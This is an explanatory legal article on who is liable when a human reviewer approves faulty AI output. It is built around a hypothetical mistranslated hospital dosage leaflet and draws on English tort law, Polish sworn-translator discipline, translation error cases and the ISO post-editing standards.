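# Who is liable when a person signs off on AI-generated work: developers, deployers and human reviewers

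## The parties, the review step and the kinds of liability

Many organisations now have an AI system draft a translation, a diagnosis or a legal brief, and have a person approve it before anyone relies on it. If the approved version is wrong and harms somebody, the claimant has to find a person or a company who is legally responsible for it. Nobody can sue or prosecute the AI system itself because AI has no legal personality, as the Law Commission explained in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales.

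The parties who may be liable fall into three roles. The developer is the company that builds an AI system and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or services. The reviewer is the person who checks the output before use and approves, changes or rejects it.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this. The Law Commission lists separate steps for preparing data, training a model, fine-tuning it (training it further for a specific task), building software around it, testing it, releasing it and monitoring it. A different company may handle each step, or one company may handle several. In the Commission's example of a medical diagnostics system, a healthcare provider orders the system from a contractor and also helps to prepare the data for fine-tuning, so it is a deployer that takes part in development. A hospital that built its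 own translation tool would be both developer and deployer. A freelance translator who runs a client's text through a translation program and corrects the result is both deployer and reviewer.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital (the deployer) buys an AI translation system from a developer and uses it to translate the discharge leaflets that patients take home. The dose of a medicine in one leaflet is 2.5 ml, but the system drops the decimal point and writes 25 ml. A freelance translator (the reviewer), whom the hospital hires directly, approves the translation without correcting the error. The patient follows the translated instructions and suffers a loss of 100,000 units of currency. The freelancer can pay at most 20,000, including insurance, while the hospital and the developer could each pay the whole sum. The example does not yet specify how carefully the freelancer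 read the leaflet.

The review step in this example is realistic. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a section of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the health providers it covers to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when accuracy is essential, the text is critical to the patient's rights or benefits, or the source contains complex or technical language. A dosage instruction would meet at least the first condition.

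The freelancer's approval is a sign-off, a recorded act such as a signature, stamp or click by which a reviewer approves an output. A sign-off proves that somebody approved the text, but it is very little evidence of what they did beforehand. Some reviewers sign without any check that could find the errors that matter. This is called nominal review, or rubber-stamping. Others do look, but accept the machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. The Law Commission describes an operator who trusts the system so much that they over-rely on it compared with other sources of information. In the leaflet case, the other evidence is the original text, which gives 2.5 ml. The record would be the same whether the freelancer never opened the original or read both texts and accepted the machine's figure.

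### The routes to liability

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a recent legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how existing law applies to AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. Few cases about such harms have reached the courts. They prepared the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group. It does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects them to consider it and probably to find it persuasive.

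Breach of contract, where one party fails to deliver what it promised, is the simplest route to liability. In the example, the hospital has one contract with the developer and another with the freelancer. The patient is a party to neither, so contract mostly determines how the three businesses divide the loss once somebody has compensated the patient. They can agree on this in advance with an indemnity clause, in which one party agrees to cover another's liability. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers and deployers are usually corporations, well placed to bargain over how they will share such risks. A freelancer has less bargaining power but can still write limits into a contract, though these apply only to the client. According to Byrne's *Caveat Translator* (2007), a translator can exclude liability for a client's consequential losses, but cannot limit liability in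 tort (the law of civil wrongs) to third parties, or liability for death or personal injury.

The patient's own claim would most likely be in negligence, which has four elements: a duty of care owed to the patient, a breach of that duty, damage to the patient, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. Byrne notes that a translator's duty can extend beyond the client to people who use the translation or are injured because of it. Whether the defendant breached the duty depends on the standard of care, the level of skill and attention the law requires. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), quotes the Taskforce's view that this standard is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and that courts will want expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done.

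All three parties can be liable for negligence. The freelancer may have read carelessly, and the hospital may have picked an unsuitable system or allowed too little time for review. The developer's duty to a patient it never meets is less settled. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, the barrister Mandagere (2026) reports the Taskforce's example of misread medical scans, in which the developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, be difficult for human radiologists to detect, and cause harm. The leaflet fits the detection condition poorly, because anyone who compares the two figures can see that they differ.

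To decide causation, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the breach, and whether harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. In the leaflet case, both the machine's error and the missed check meet the first test, because either a correct translation or a proper review would have spared the patient. The developer might reply that the freelancer's failure was an intervening cause that breaks the chain between its own conduct and the harm. The Law Commission describes an intervening cause as something unconnected with the original conduct, and it is hard to see a reviewer's failure to catch an error as unconnected with the error. Proof may matter more than doctrine here. A patient can use the sign-off to show that the freelancer approved the leaflet, but may need expensive experts and technical details that the developer protects as trade secrets to show why an AI system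 produced a given output.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its staff commit in their work. Mishcon de Reya explains that, because an AI is not a legal person, no one can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, only for a person who misused it. If the hospital had employed the translator, the patient could sue the hospital for the translator's negligence. The rule does not normally cover a freelancer who is genuinely in business on their own account.

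English law may also fill the gap through the non-delegable duty that hospitals owe their patients. A hospital can hand a task to someone else but remains responsible for it. Clyde & Co reports the Taskforce's view that an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI diagnostic tool was defective. Mishcon de Reya reads this as applying even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. A dosage instruction for a patient going home looks like part of the same care, but the Taskforce's example concerned diagnosis, so a court would have to extend that reasoning to dosage instructions. A hospital that paid damages could then try to recover money from the developer, either under their contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one liable party claim a share from another.

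Under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The claim is against the producer, which in the leaflet case is the developer. The Law Commission notes that one purpose of the regime is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. The patient can use the regime only if software counts as a product. Clyde & Co thinks that software on its own does not fit easily within the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987; radiology equipment with AI built in might qualify, but a chatbot probably would not.

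A new EU directive adapts product liability to the digital age and extends it to software, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. If the translation system was sold after that date, a product liability claim over the same leaflet could be possible in Spain but doubtful in England.

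The remaining kinds of liability are meant to punish or to protect the public, and the patient cannot rely on them for compensation. The body that licenses or registers a practitioner can discipline them with a warning, suspension or expulsion. The Law Commission gives the example of a lawyer who cites cases that an AI system made up. The lawyer will almost certainly have breached their regulatory obligations. The freelancer can be disciplined this way only if they belong to a body with such rules.

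Criminal liability for a false certificate depends on what the signer knew. According to the Law Commission, a conviction for perjury requires proof that the person making the statement knew it was false or did not believe it. Perjury concerns sworn statements and the like, so a hospital form would usually fall under other offences, some of which accept recklessness in place of knowledge. But all of these offences raise the question of what exactly was false. Suppose the freelancer's sign-off reads "I have compared this translation with the original". That statement is true if the freelancer made the comparison and missed the decimal point, but a freelancer who never opened the original has knowingly certified something false, even without any idea that the dose is wrong.

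### The cheapest preventer and the defendant who cannot pay

The patient can use these routes to work out whom to sue. Economists who study law instead ask how to assign losses so that accidents and their prevention cost least overall. The best-known answer comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he proposed replacing fault with strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider", roughly the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He wanted to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, spreading risk, and running the legal system.

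Any of the three parties in the example could arguably be the one able to prevent the error most cheaply. The developer could write a routine, once for all customers, that compares the numbers in the original with those in the translation. The hospital could keep dosage instructions out of the system altogether. The freelancer could compare two figures in a few seconds, but would have to do so on every leaflet without lapses. Much of the disagreement over who should pay is about which of these precautions is cheapest. If nobody can tell in advance whom a court will choose, each party may do too little in the hope that another will be held responsible.

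The principle also combines three roles that different parties may fill. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) distinguish the party who can reduce a risk most cheaply, the party who can most cheaply do less of the risky activity, and the party best able to bear the loss. The difference between care and activity matters for the hospital because a court can usually judge whether somebody took care over one leaflet, but would find it much harder to judge whether the hospital should have put so many leaflets through the system. Carbonara and colleagues argue that the law influences activity levels mainly through its rule for accidents that happen although everyone was careful, because whoever bears those losses has a reason to cut back.

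Any rule that places the loss on one party assumes that this party can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when it cannot. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the loss. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

An injurer with assets *y* smaller than *L* can never lose more than *y*. Under strict liability, and if indifferent to risk, this injurer therefore minimises

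*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

In Shavell's example, a person with assets of 30,000 faces a liability of 100,000 and treats it as a liability of 30,000. A precaution that costs 500 and lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth taking, because it reduces expected losses by 1,000. But it saves this person only 300, so they will not take it.

Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because injurers who take due care owe nothing, which gives them a stronger reason to take it. If their assets are low enough, even this is not enough to make them take due care. Insurance does not necessarily solve the problem either. A person with assets of 30,000 who buys cover for 100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay themselves, so they may sensibly buy less cover or none.

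In the leaflet case, the freelancer can pay at most 20,000. A patient who sues only the freelancer and wins in full is still 80,000 short, unless the rules for dividing a loss between defendants let the patient collect the rest from the hospital or the developer. The hospital would also recover at most 20,000 if it paid the patient and then relied on an indemnity clause in the freelancer's contract.

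Who should bear the loss of 100,000 from the leaflet? If the law makes the reviewer pay as much of it as they can, will that lead to real checking?

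## How translation law assigns fault for errors

Translation law is a useful source of rules on who is at fault when a signed text is wrong. Translators were responsible for the accuracy of their texts long before machines drafted any, and some certify other people's translations as well as their own. Much of this law consists of general contract and negligence rules, which lawyers extend by analogy because courts have rarely had to apply them to translators.

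### Contract terms and the duty of care

A translator who delivers a faulty text has usually broken the contract with the client. Many translators try to limit their liability in advance. Michael Ansaldi, a law professor and translator whose 1999 article is one of Byrne's main sources, recommended a clause that excludes consequential losses and limits the client to a refund. He also suggested borrowing a formula from accountants, who guarantee only that they prepared financial statements by generally accepted procedures, not that the statements are true and correct.

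Agencies often go further. The trade magazine tcworld describes standard terms that exclude all liability, cap it at the value of the order, or give the client only five days after delivery to make a claim. A cap at the order value can leave the client with nearly all of the loss, because even for a company brochure, printing can easily cost ten times as much as the translation, according to the magazine. Such terms are probably unenforceable, according to the same article, because a reference to a website does not make them part of the contract and EU liability directives override them. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also restricts such terms.

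None of these clauses binds the patient in the leaflet case, but the patient must show that the freelancer owed them a duty of care. Byrne takes the test for this from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), in which investors sued a company's auditors over its accounts. He regards auditors as similar to translators because both provide information for others to use. On his account, a duty exists when four conditions hold:

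1. The information serves a particular purpose.
2. The client makes that purpose known when commissioning the work.
3. The provider knows that the recipient will get the information in order to use it for that purpose.
4. The provider knows that the recipient will probably rely on it without checking it independently.

The investors in *Caparo* sued over financial losses and failed. English courts find a duty more readily when carelessness causes bodily injury, so a patient who took ten times the right dose would have a better chance of establishing one. The leaflet also seems to meet all four conditions. The freelancer knows what a discharge leaflet is for, and a patient who needs a translation is unlikely to be able to check it against the original.

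The fourth condition matters most when several people check the same text. A translator who sends a draft to a client with its own reviser can argue that someone else was going to check it. The last person to sign cannot argue this, so a claim against the final reviewer tends to be stronger under the test.

A translator cannot avoid the duty by failing to ask what the text is for. Byrne argues that if professionals normally ask, a court will probably hold that the translator fell short of accepted practice and owed the duty anyway. A client who uses the translation for a different purpose weakens its own claim.

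### The standard of care and the elementary error

The law requires a translator to have the skill of an ordinary member of the profession and to work in what Ansaldi calls a "good and workmanlike manner". A translator who claims a specialism has to meet the standard of that specialism. If a generalist accepts a difficult engineering text, a court would probably excuse some errors that a general translator could not reasonably be expected to avoid. It would be less forgiving towards someone who advertised as an engineering translator. Freelancers often promote a specialism to find work, which raises the standard a court will apply to them.

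Byrne also argues that translators bear more liability than someone who only passes information on. He borrows the distinction from Mary Mowat's work on librarians. A librarian who hands over a document is an intermediary, while one who writes a report from several documents adds intellectual value and becomes a producer of information, with greater liability for its accuracy. A translator could count as an intermediary only if translation meant replacing each word with its equivalent, which can't produce an adequate professional translation. Translators interpret, clarify and rephrase, so Byrne classes them as producers.

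This argument by analogy fits a reviewer of machine output less well, because a reviewer who approves a draft unchanged has written none of the text. If liability depended on how much of the wording a person contributed, that reviewer would be less liable than one who rewrote half the draft. The better reading is that the reviewer contributes a judgement that the text is right, which is what the client paid for.

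Although translators are producers, they do not guarantee that their work is free of errors. They supply a service, so a court is more likely to judge how they worked than whether the finished text is perfect. Byrne compares translators, who sometimes make mistakes, to surgeons, who sometimes lose patients. A translator who can prove that they worked carefully and appropriately may therefore escape liability for an error that remains. Ansaldi advised translators to keep clear records of how they dealt with problematic passages, because they would need these as evidence.

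He also thought this defence fails for routine work. Where a task needs no special skill or judgement, a translator can be liable even after following every proper procedure. Ansaldi calls the typical mistake a "schoolboy howler". Part of the reasoning is that an elementary error suggests nobody checked the work properly, whatever the records show. But his version goes further and comes close to strict liability for simple mistakes.

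The wrong dose in the leaflet is a slip of this kind. Copying "2.5 ml" takes no linguistic judgement, so proof that the freelancer compared the two texts in full might not help their defence much. The patient would have a much weaker claim for the same injury if the original had contained an ambiguous clinical term and the freelancer had researched it, chosen one of two defensible readings and kept notes.

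Cichoń (2020), in *Odpowiedzialność prawna tłumaczy* ("The legal liability of translators"), explains that under Article 471 of the Polish Civil Code, translators must compensate for damage from a badly performed contract unless they can prove that they took due care. In an English negligence claim, by contrast, the claimant has to prove the lack of care. Cichoń lists transposed dates and digits among the most common errors, and medicine specifications among the texts in which a small slip can do great damage. She also notes that Polish legislation gives no method for assessing translation quality, which leaves much to the judge in each case.

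### Sworn translators and signed certificates

In some countries, a court or the state also appoints sworn translators, whose stamp gives a translation official standing. Poland has one of the most complete systems. Its Sworn Translator Act, Kancelaria Sejmu's *Ustawa z dnia 25 listopada 2004 r. o zawodzie tłumacza przysięgłego* (2004), requires candidates to have a degree and a clean criminal record and to pass a written and oral examination in translating into and out of Polish. They then take an oath before the Minister of Justice, who enters them on a public list. The minister orders each translator's seal from the Polish Mint, and the seal shows the translator's name, language and number on the list.

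The Act also allows a sworn translator to check and certify translations by "other persons". Polish law has therefore let a reviewer sign somebody else's draft since 2004, although the wording does not mention machines. The translator owes "particular diligence" in this work too, and must record every job in a register, with the client, document, type of work, number of pages and fee. An inspector could see from the register that a translator had certified another person's text, but the required entries do not include how long the translator spent on it or what they compared.

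Sworn translators who stamp a translation face three kinds of liability. The first is civil liability under the Civil Code, which applies to all translators.

Cichoń describes Polish court procedure, under which translators who fail to appear or refuse work without good reason can be fined up to 3,000 złoty, and those who persist can be detained for up to 30 days. These penalties enforce attendance and delivery more than accuracy. Article 233 of the Polish Criminal Code punishes a translator who submits a false translation as evidence and, since 2016, covers some unintentional cases that expose the public interest to substantial harm. That is wider than perjury in England, which does not cover honest mistakes.

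The third kind is disciplinary, and it has the fullest record of how translators' errors are judged. *What Are Sworn Translators Punished For?* (Kubacki and Gościński, 2015) analyses the work of Poland's disciplinary commission from October 2005 to the end of 2014. The commission received 412 applications, imposed 307 penalties and acquitted 63 people. Most penalties were mild. There were 151 admonitions and 124 reprimands, but only 29 suspensions and three removals from the profession. Parliament has since added a fine of between 10% and 100% of the average wage.

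Many of the errors were elementary. One translator dropped the word "not" and told a judge that a sentenced person was in prison. Another turned an "overdraft limit" into a "limit overdrawn", which could have lost the client a bank loan. In the case closest to nominal review, a translator of Ukrainian opened an earlier translation of a standard document to use as a template. The translator was distracted and changed nothing in it, so the client received a certified translation of a different document.

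The commission draws roughly the same line as Ansaldi. According to Kubacki and Gościński, it does not punish minor flaws of style, because sworn translators work alone, under time pressure, and at rates too low to pay for a proofreader. But it expects them to work in a way that rules out mistakes in copying numbers, such as 5257 for 3257. It does not penalise every wrong digit, and considers the number of errors and their consequences. A tenfold error in a dose would count heavily against the translator because of its consequences.

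These findings deserve some caution because, although translators appealed in only 12 cases, the courts reduced the penalty, acquitted the translator or ended the proceedings in most of the appeals they decided. Gugała (2026), an advocate and sworn translator, objects in *Uwagi do funkcjonowania modelu odpowiedzialności zawodowej tłumaczy przysięgłych w Polsce* that the Minister of Justice both brings cases and appoints the people who decide them, can replace those people at any time, and often chooses the ministry's own officials. The system also does little for an injured person. Only the minister or a provincial governor can start proceedings, though a client can ask them to, and the penalties do not include compensation.

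Italy has no comparable statute. *Regulation of the Profession of Sworn (Legal) Translators and Interpreters* (Koźbiał and Nikitina, 2024) describes Italy's rules as fragmentary. It estimates that between 727 and 1,201 legal translators and interpreters work for Italian courts, while Poland, with roughly a third fewer people, has about 9,579 sworn translators. Polish criminal courts can also call on people outside the official list if they have adequate knowledge of the language and take an oath for the occasion.

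The United States and the United Kingdom mostly rely on a signed certificate of accuracy. US immigration rules, for example, require the translator to certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate from the language. The UK government's guidance on certified translations accepts the name of either the translator or a representative of the translation company, so the person who vouches for the text may never have read it. Signing such a certificate requires no state examination or seal. If the translation is wrong, the client can sue for breach of contract or negligence. Disciplinary and criminal liability are as limited as for the freelancer in the leaflet case.

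### When an agency stands in between

Many clients contract with an agency, which passes the work to a freelancer under a separate contract. The agency has promised the client a translation of a certain quality, so it breaks that contract if the text is bad, even if the freelancer made every mistake. It can then try to recover its loss from the freelancer. The client can sue the freelancer directly only for negligence. If the hospital in the leaflet case had used an agency, it would have had a contract claim against a business that could perhaps pay more than the freelancer's 20,000.

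In 2020, a Polish court dealt with such a chain in a dispute over machine translation. According to Slator's *Poland Machine Translation Ruling*, an agency had agreed in 2013 to translate a book into English, promising a professional translator and a native-speaking editor who knew the field. It hired a computer science student who had once won a national English competition for schools. He ran 92% of the book through Google Translate and corrected the output. The text arrived late, with numerous errors and some passages still in Polish. The client refused to pay and hired another agency to redo the translation.

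The first agency sued for its fee and lost. The court relied on an expert witness, the lawyer and linguist Wojciech Woloszyk, who found the text unfit for publication. The court held that a professional translator needs university training in translation, knowledge of its rules, and practical experience and expertise in the subject, and that the student did not qualify. It added that if the agency had known about the free tool, this could amount to a gross violation of professional practice. The agency had to pay the costs of the proceedings, and its appeal was still pending in February 2021.

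The ruling placed the loss on the business that had promised a competent human check but did not provide one. The student's own liability was not in dispute, and the client was contesting a bill rather than claiming damages. Woloszyk believed the ruling was the first Polish judgment to consider both a free machine translation tool and an agency's responsibility for supervising quality.

### Translated instructions as part of the product

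If a product manual is mistranslated, EU law holds the manufacturer responsible rather than the agency or the translator. Byrne explains the reasoning as it stood in 2007. Manufacturers must supply instructions in the language of each country where they sell, and cannot contract out of this duty. The law treats a translated manual as technical documentation in its own right, subject to the same rules as the original. A technical product is incomplete without its manual, so an error that prevents people from using the product safely makes the product itself defective, and those who make and sell defective products are responsible for them.

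An injured user therefore does not need to find out who translated the manual or how carefully they worked. The manufacturer may also have to withdraw the product, because its declaration that the product meets EU requirements (the CE declaration) is not valid without a complete and accurate manual. The instructions must also guard against misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The manufacturer can try to recover its losses from its translation agency, but their contract may cap the agency's liability at the price of the order.

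It makes no difference to the user whether a person or a machine wrote the faulty sentence. However, these rules do not cover the hospital leaflet, because it comes from a care provider and is not part of the medicine's packaging.

### Four errors and who paid for them

Byrne's account of a bread-making machine sold in Germany in 1996 illustrates the product rules. The English manual described the release of steam as normal, but the German translation had "smoke" instead of "steam". Some machines had a fault that made them overheat and give off poisonous smoke, and users who had read the manual let the smoke fill the room. The regional health and safety institute in Düsseldorf investigated two cases and blamed the translation. The manufacturer recalled the machine and compensated the users.

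The translator could have argued that the fault in the appliance caused the harm. Byrne replies that people normally unplug a smoking appliance, and that these users kept going because the manual reassured them. Both the fault and the manual were causes, just as the machine's error and the missed check are in the leaflet case. The mistake was also elementary, since any bilingual dictionary distinguishes *Dampf* (steam) from *Rauch* (smoke). The translator would have been in a poor position under Ansaldi's rule, but neither the users nor the manufacturer seems to have sued. Byrne suggests that the parties may have settled out of court, or that the fault in the appliance drew attention away from the manual.

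The cause of the November 1996 gas explosion in San Juan, Puerto Rico, was much harder to trace. The explosion killed 33 people and injured more than 80. Over the course of a week, people had reported a smell of gas in the building, and the San Juan Gas Company had sent several crews, who drilled test holes in the street but did not find the leak. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed poor training by the company's owner, Enron. Some of the training relied on a bilingual trainer and translated materials, and the Board could not determine whether the translations were accurate. The company mainly told its staff to read the documents and never tested whether they had understood them.

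A faulty translation may explain why the crews missed the leak, but they may also never have read the materials. Byrne thinks the materials could have supported a negligence case against Enron, but does not report who compensated the victims. A claim against the translator would probably have failed without proof that a particular error led a particular crew to miss the leak.

No professional translator was involved in the Berlin knee-implant case. *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants* (Fakler, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) describes how a German hospital began to use an American knee prosthesis in May 2006. It came in two versions, one for use with bone cement and one without. The English label on the cemented version read "non-modular cemented", which hospital staff took to mean "non-cemented". By March 2007, surgeons had implanted the component without cement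 in 47 consecutive patients. When the article appeared that December, 30 had undergone a second operation and four more were waiting for one.

Several people could have caught the mistake. The package contained German instructions. The two versions had visibly different surfaces, one porous and one smooth, but neither the surgeons nor the theatre staff noticed. A manufacturer's representative attended operations to advise on the new implant while the components were on the wrong shelves. The staff realised the mistake only when the manufacturer put a German sticker reading "without cement" on the other version. Everyone after the first misreading seems to have relied on it, so the later checks were not really independent.

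Fakler and colleagues hold that the surgeon remains ultimately responsible for using an implant correctly, but they also criticise the manufacturer's training of its representative and a gap in the law, which required product information in German but not a German label on the package. One newspaper report they cite covers a complaint against both St. Hedwig hospital and the manufacturer. Fakler and colleagues do not say who paid for the second operations.

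New York's Chinese-language ballots in the 2000 elections contained errors because nobody had taken on the job of checking them. The labels for the Democratic and Republican boxes were swapped, and the Cantonese instructions on the voter helpline were so poor that some callers reportedly needed the English version to understand them. The translation company said that the city's Elections Board was responsible for corrections. The Board could not have made them because its Asian staff, according to the press report that Byrne quotes, consisted of "one gentleman who speaks some Chinese and a couple of Koreans".

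Byrne faults both the company, for delivering such important work without quality control, and the Board, for cutting corners or not understanding what it was buying. He also says the labels may have been swapped during layout, after the translator had finished. Many Chinese Americans blamed the government and saw the errors as a sign of its indifference to them. Byrne doesn't mention anyone paying compensation, and the harm from a vote for the wrong candidate is hard to value in money. If the contract had named the party responsible for the final check, the company and the Board would have known who was supposed to catch the errors.

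### Why there are so few rulings

None of the four cases led to a known judgment against a translator. Ansaldi reviewed ten years of US federal and state rulings and also found none that held a translator liable for a poor translation. Searches covering 20 years of legal journals found no article on the subject. Byrne repeated the exercise with legal databases and the internet, with no more success. He admits that neither search was exhaustive, but if such lawsuits were common, there would have been more evidence of them.

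Later evidence does little to change this. In an online discussion among translators (Hinds and Murray, 2015), Henry Hinds wrote that he had been asking colleagues for years whether they knew of a translator who had been held liable, and had never heard of one. He concluded that liability insurance was unnecessary, though his evidence is only anecdotal. The Polish ruling of 2020 cost an agency its fee but did not penalize the translator.

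The Polish disciplinary record makes it hard to believe the explanation is that translators seldom make harmful mistakes. The commission imposed about 33 penalties a year. Some were for matters such as badly kept registers, but by far the most common charge was a breach of the basic duty of diligence, impartiality and compliance with the law. Under this system, nobody had to prove a financial loss or pay for a lawsuit to get a translator punished.

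More likely, the losses end up with somebody else. A user with a defective manual can claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and has no reason to pursue a freelancer with few assets. A contract clause may limit the manufacturer's own claim to the price of the translation. Other disputes end in a settlement, which leaves no ruling for a researcher to find, or fail for lack of proof, as a claim over the San Juan training materials probably would have. Many people never claim. A German computer magazine found in 1996 that most consumer electronics manuals were defective in some way and, as Byrne reports, that their users would have been entitled to compensation.

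The scarcity also limits how reliable the doctrine is. Ansaldi and Byrne predict that courts would be lenient towards careful work and strict about elementary errors, but the nearest thing to a test of these predictions is the practice of a disciplinary commission in one country. A freelancer who signs a translation could in theory face claims from the client and from anyone the text injures, but has had little reason to expect a judgment for damages. A sworn translator in Poland has had a real, if modest, reason to fear a reprimand.

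## Standards and rules for people who check machine translation

Courts tend to judge translators by how they worked, so a translator accused of careless checking needs an agreed description of how to check carefully, which professional standards provide. These standards are voluntary unless a contract or law adopts them, but an expert witness could use them to explain what a competent translator would have done. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the two main standards, one for human drafts and one for machine drafts.

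### Revision by a second person

ISO's *Translation services* (2015), known as ISO 17100, describes how a provider should produce a translation. The translator first checks their own work. A second person then revises it by comparing it with the source text to see whether it suits the agreed purpose. Finally, a project manager confirms that the job meets its specifications. The provider and client can also agree to add proofreading or a review, in which a subject specialist reads the translation without the original.

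Standards have not always firmly required revisers to compare the translation with the source. An earlier European standard, EN 15038 from 2006, required a reviser other than the translator but asked for a comparison only "as required by the project", which *Empirical studies of revision* calls vague. ISO (2019), in its vocabulary for the field, describes revision as examining the entire translation against the source, so a spot check does not qualify. It also says that people in the industry use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably.

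The choice of word can matter a lot. In the leaflet case, a pharmacist who read only the translation might find a dose of 25 ml suspicious. A linguist without medical knowledge would have no reason to question it, because the sentence reads well. Only someone who looks at the original can see that the dose should be 2.5 ml.

ISO 17100 also sets qualifications for translators and revisers. A translator needs a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. The student who corrected the Polish book probably met none of these conditions. A reviser must meet one of them and have translated or revised texts in the subject concerned.

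Professional associations give similar advice. The American Translators Association's *revision and its kin* recommends a reviser who has both texts and is at least as qualified as the translator. The *Community Translation Revision Guidelines* (2024) from AUSIT, the Australian association, warns that revisers who do not know the subject may introduce new errors. A reviser focused on a typing mistake can also overlook a major error of meaning.

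Under ISO 17100, a provider that subcontracts any of this work "shall retain full responsibility" for meeting the standard. An agency cannot excuse a missing revision by blaming its freelancer. This responsibility is for following the process and does not by itself entitle an injured reader to compensation. A client whose contract refers to ISO 17100 could sue the agency for breach of contract if it did not follow the standard.

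The same rule is harder on a freelancer who works without an agency, because ISO counts individual translators as providers. If the hospital had ordered an ordinary human translation of the leaflet under ISO 17100, the freelancer would have had to find and pay the second person.

### Correcting a machine's draft

ISO 18587, published as ISO's *Translation services* (2017), covers post-editing, in which a person corrects machine output. ISO 17100 does not cover this work. A post-editor works with the source text, the machine's draft and the final translation. Their task is to check that the draft is accurate and comprehensible, correct its errors and make it more readable.

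ISO 18587 distinguishes two levels of post-editing. Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims for a "merely comprehensible text". The choice depends on the purpose of the translation and the client's requirements. The standard's requirements cover only full post-editing. Light post-editing appears only in an annex for information, so a provider's ISO 18587 certificate is not evidence of how it handles light post-editing.

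This distinction could decide who was at fault for the leaflet. "Take 25 ml" is comprehensible, so if the hospital had ordered light post-editing, the freelancer could argue that they delivered what the contract asked for. The hospital could reply that all post-editing includes checking accuracy, but it would have to explain why it chose the lighter level for a dosage instruction. The patient is not bound by that choice and would have good grounds to blame the hospital for it.

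*ISO 18587*, a guide for translation companies, explains that post-editors need the same qualifications as translators under ISO 17100. Revisers under ISO 17100 also need experience in the subject. Someone who checks a machine's medical translation may therefore not need the previous work on medical texts that is required to check a colleague's, even though nobody else may read the text before the patient does.

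ISO 18587 has no separate clause on revision by a second person. Balbo, in *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, describes an unresolved dispute about whether post-editing counts as revision. Some experts say it does, treating the machine as the translator and the post-editor as the reviser. Others regard the post-edited text as a first translation that nobody has revised yet.

On the first view, the freelancer's approval of the leaflet completes the process, while on the second, another translator should still have compared the leaflet with the original. This extra check would cost more, but it would give another chance to catch a wrong dose before the leaflet reached the patient. It would also weaken a claim against the freelancer, who would no longer be the last person to check the text.

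ISO 18587 sets no requirements for developers. ISO limited the standard to work done after the machine produces a draft, because translation systems were changing too quickly for a standard to keep up. It also said that no system could match a human translator, so the final quality still depended on people. Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2017, but the standard still places every requirement on the provider and the post-editor.

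### The unfinished revision of ISO 18587

An ISO committee has been revising the standard since October 2023. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for the UK's Association of Translation Companies, gave October 2026 as the expected publication date, but the committee missed that date. ISO closed the comment period on a second committee draft on 29 March 2026, and the next draft, published in Germany as DIN's *Translation services* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November. The 2017 edition is therefore still current.

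The draft covers more kinds of AI. Crossley reported that the committee had wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation", to include generative AI, but dropped the idea because ISO did not allow such a change to the title and scope of an existing standard. The committee seems to have since found a way to make the change, because the British notice of the draft, from BSI, is titled *Translation services. Post-editing of non-human translation output. Requirements*. The notice also excludes the nature and functioning of the AI systems from the scope, so the new edition would still place no requirements on developers.

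The draft would require more of providers. The table of contents in DIN's *Übersetzungsdienstleistungen* (2026) lists clauses on responsibility for subcontracted work and on revision, and the 2017 edition has no separate clause for either. If the final text makes revision by a second person compulsory, it will settle Balbo's dispute for post-editing and reduce the cost saving.

The draft also has a clause on whether a text is suitable for machine translation and post-editing, with a list of questions in an annex. According to Crossley, this is meant to help project managers decide. It could also help a claimant, because following the clause would mean considering whether a dosage leaflet was suitable for machine translation, and a provider that skipped that step would find it harder to blame everything on the post-editor.

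The revision of ISO 17100 is further behind: ISO lists it as a newly registered project for which a working group has prepared a draft. Balbo reports that some of those involved want to merge the two standards because translators now use machine suggestions in work that counts as human translation.

### The American health rule and translation labels

US health providers have less choice about human review. According to eCFR, a machine translation of a text as critical as the leaflet "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator". This duty falls on the "covered entity", not on the developer or the translator. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, explains that the term includes recipients of federal funding, such as a hospital, and the health department's own programmes.

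Hiring a reviewer may not be enough for a hospital to comply, because the same section of the regulations also requires its language services to be "accurate and timely". If a qualified freelancer reviews the leaflet and misses the wrong dose, the hospital has met the review requirement but has given the patient an inaccurate translation.

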